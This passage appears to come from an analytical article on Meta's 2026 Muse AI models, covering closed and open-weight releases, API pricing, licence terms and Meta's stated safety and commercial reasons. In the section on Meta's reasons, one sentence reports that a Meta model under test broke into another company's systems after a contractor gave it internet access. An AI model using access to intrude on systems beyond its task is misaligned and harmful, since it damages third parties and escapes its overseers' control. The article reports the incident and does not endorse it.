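Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called Muse Spark a closed model, "in a pivot from the company's prior open-source strategy". Muse Spark was the first model from Wang's division, as Avocado was supposed to be, which supports Business Insider's identification of Muse Spark as Avocado.

At first people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products, mainly the Meta AI app and website. CNBC and Bloomberg had described such a closed launch as a possibility. Fortune (2026) wrote that access would be limited in this way "at least for the moment". On launch day Zuckerberg posted on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

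Meta also published new safety rules that day, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a more rigorous version of its 2025 framework. The rules cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In a safety report on Muse Spark dated 28 April, Meta (2026) concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI". That conclusion was about a model running on Meta's servers, behind Meta's filters, and does not establish whether the weights would have been safe to publish.

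### Selling access

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented it as a model for "agentic" work, in which an AI system carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. It was the first model on the new Meta Model API, through which outside developers pay Meta to use its models. A year earlier, Meta's chief financial officer had told investors that the company was not really thinking about outside uses for its computing capacity.

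*Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that output from Meta's model cost a fraction of the $25 to $50 per million tokens that close rivals charged (a token is a word or part of one). Zuckerberg said other labs' pricing was "very extreme" and had "very high margins". The article also points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, while rivals that depend on API fees and subscriptions cannot.

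A cheap API pushes rivals to lower their prices, much as the free Llama models did, while Meta keeps the weights private. But it doesn't bring the help from outside developers that Zuckerberg had also hoped for.

### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

On 5 August Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 with Muse Code, a program that uses the model to write and test software. Meta said it had trained the two together, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*.

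Five days later Zuckerberg published "The Future is for Everyone", a 6,500-word essay in which he again explained why he favours open source (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". An independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. According to Axios, the board could find that a model failed the criteria but could not make Meta publish one that passed.

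Meta distilled the 30-billion-weight Muse Glimmer from a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, without Llama's size limit or list of banned uses. These terms were better than Llama users ever had, but the model was small, and Glimmer alone would not have set Meta apart from Google and OpenAI.

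The larger model took longer than "coming weeks" suggested. In the meantime, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would open that version's weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Two releases in October

On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and a second version, Muse Wonder Full, which it described as "our most capable models" in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Developers can pay for Muse Wonder through the API or use it in Muse Code, and Muse Wonder Full is for Muse Code subscribers. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's PyTorch team also announced the release in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

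| Model | Date in 2026 | Access at launch | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Meta AI app and website | private | none |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | paid API | private | none |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Muse Code and paid API | private at launch; see Muse Spark Open | none at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | download | public | Apache 2.0 |
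| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Muse Code and paid API | private | none |
| Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | paid API (Muse Wonder only) and Muse Code | private | none |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | download, and other companies' APIs | public | Muse Model License |

Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, saw a second reversal, back towards openness. The extent of this reversal depends on whether Meta's best model is open, how long outsiders wait for weights, the terms on which they get them, and Meta's reasons for keeping the rest private.

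### Whether the best model is open

Meta's most capable model was not available to download at any point between April and October 2026. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it was already selling two newer models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

Muse Spark Open is fairly close to Muse Spark 1.3. The long and expensive first stage of training produces a "base model", which the developer then teaches to follow instructions and use tools. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, so outsiders now have the foundation of a product that Meta was still selling. Muse Wonder has what Meta calls a larger and stronger base, which nobody outside the company has.

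Comparisons with other companies' models show a wider gap. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks the Muse Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. It places Muse Spark Open below GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models that had been out for two or three months. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Kimi K3 scored 85. At choosing and using software tools, Muse Spark Open scored higher than every rival that Meta listed.

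Muse Spark Open was not Meta's best model, but it had no close competitor among American open-weight models. According to Meta's own figures, reported by Riley, it scored 61.8 on a test of agentic work, while the open models from Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia scored 31.1 and 27.2. Lambert thought Muse Spark Open and another new American model had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Nine months after he had dismissed Llama, Meta was again the leading American developer of open-weight models.

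### How long the weights lag

Meta published Llama 3.1's weights on the day it announced the model. It released Muse Spark Open 190 days after the closed launch of Muse Spark, but the two are different versions, and Meta has not published the weights of the original April model or of Muse Spark 1.1. It released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 71 days after that version's launch and 66 days after Zuckerberg's promise.

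A ten-week delay matters little for many uses if the published model is as good as the one Meta had been selling, and Muse Spark Open nearly was. Meta gave it extra safety training before publishing it. Many observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, because it came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and performed worse. Lambert thought they should have compared it with Muse Spark 1.2. It scored only one point lower than that version on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests.

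Only one delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights can be measured so far, which gives little basis for predicting the next. A company planning its products around Meta's open models would need to know whether each version's weights will be released, and roughly when. Meta announced the release of version 1.2 in advance but declined to comment on 1.3.

### The terms

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the new Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Riley, developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Products built on the model must carry a label with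 its name, and the licence forbids using the model for military purposes or in critical infrastructure.

Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month, twelve times Riley's figure. A hosting company with revenue of $50 million a year, for example, would need Meta's permission on Riley's figure but not on Lambert's. Riley's description is probably the safer guide because it is more specific about which companies the rule covers and how to count their revenue.

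Llama 2's size limit affected only the very largest companies, but on either figure, much smaller hosting companies now need an agreement with Meta. The rule also protects Meta's own API, because a large host cannot use the free weights to undercut Meta without its consent.

Lambert also objects that the licence's conditions extend to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. This leaves it unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open. Meta had relaxed its rules on such training with Llama 3.1. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but a company with cautious lawyers may not want to rely on this expectation.

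Muse Spark Open is still an open-weight model, because anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights. This gives developers most of the control that the 2024 letter promised them. Like Llama, it is not strictly open source, because the licence restricts what people may use it for.

### The reasons Meta gives

After the October releases, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wanted to keep offering good open alternatives, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg. Kitson wrote that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and mentioned no plan to publish its weights later. In December 2025, unnamed people had said that Meta might keep one model closed, and by October 2026 the executive in charge was describing that approach as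 Meta's general practice.

There is good evidence that safety affected how Meta released Muse Spark Open. Meta says that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it added safety training for that reason, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without Meta's filters. It also says the model met its framework's thresholds for release. Meta may have spent some of the 71 days on this work. But it published the weights with only a shorter document of detailed results, and said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". Any problem disclosed in the full report would come to light too late to affect copies people had already downloaded.

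The safety case for keeping Muse Wonder closed is weaker. Wang's remark, as Kitson reports it, was about advanced models in general and cited no test result. In September he had told Axios (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026) that safety was one of the most important topics inside the company because more powerful models were on the way. By then Meta had had its own incident, in which a model being tested broke into another company's systems after a contractor gave it internet access. Even so, Wang said Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety. Safety could still have been a motive, since a model can be safe enough to develop and sell but too dangerous to release openly. But Meta had not publicly identified a danger that would explain keeping Muse Wonder closed.

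Muse Spark Open also weakens one of the reasons Zuckerberg gave investors in July 2025, that models were becoming too big for outsiders to use. It has about twice as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 model, but Meta ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, and seven outside companies offered it through their own APIs on the day it came out. Zuckerberg's other commercial worry, that sharing a model might mainly help competitors, still applies, especially to Muse Wonder, which competes directly with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

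Kitson suggests a regulatory reason for opening Muse Spark, since the European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation rules. This was probably a weak incentive, because models that pose "systemic risk" are not exempt whatever their licence, and Constantin notes that the exemption does not extend to frontier models. Wang gave a more plausible motive. He expects open models to dominate the industry and wants that work to be centred in the United States, and he welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open.

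Zuckerberg had meanwhile changed what he asked of other companies. In 2024 he argued that publishing weights would stop a few firms from controlling AI. In September 2026 he told the *Sources* podcast that some labs were "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He was objecting to models that the public could not use at all. Meta can sell access to Muse Wonder and keep its weights private without contradicting this objection, but its users then depend on Meta in the way his 2024 letter warned about.
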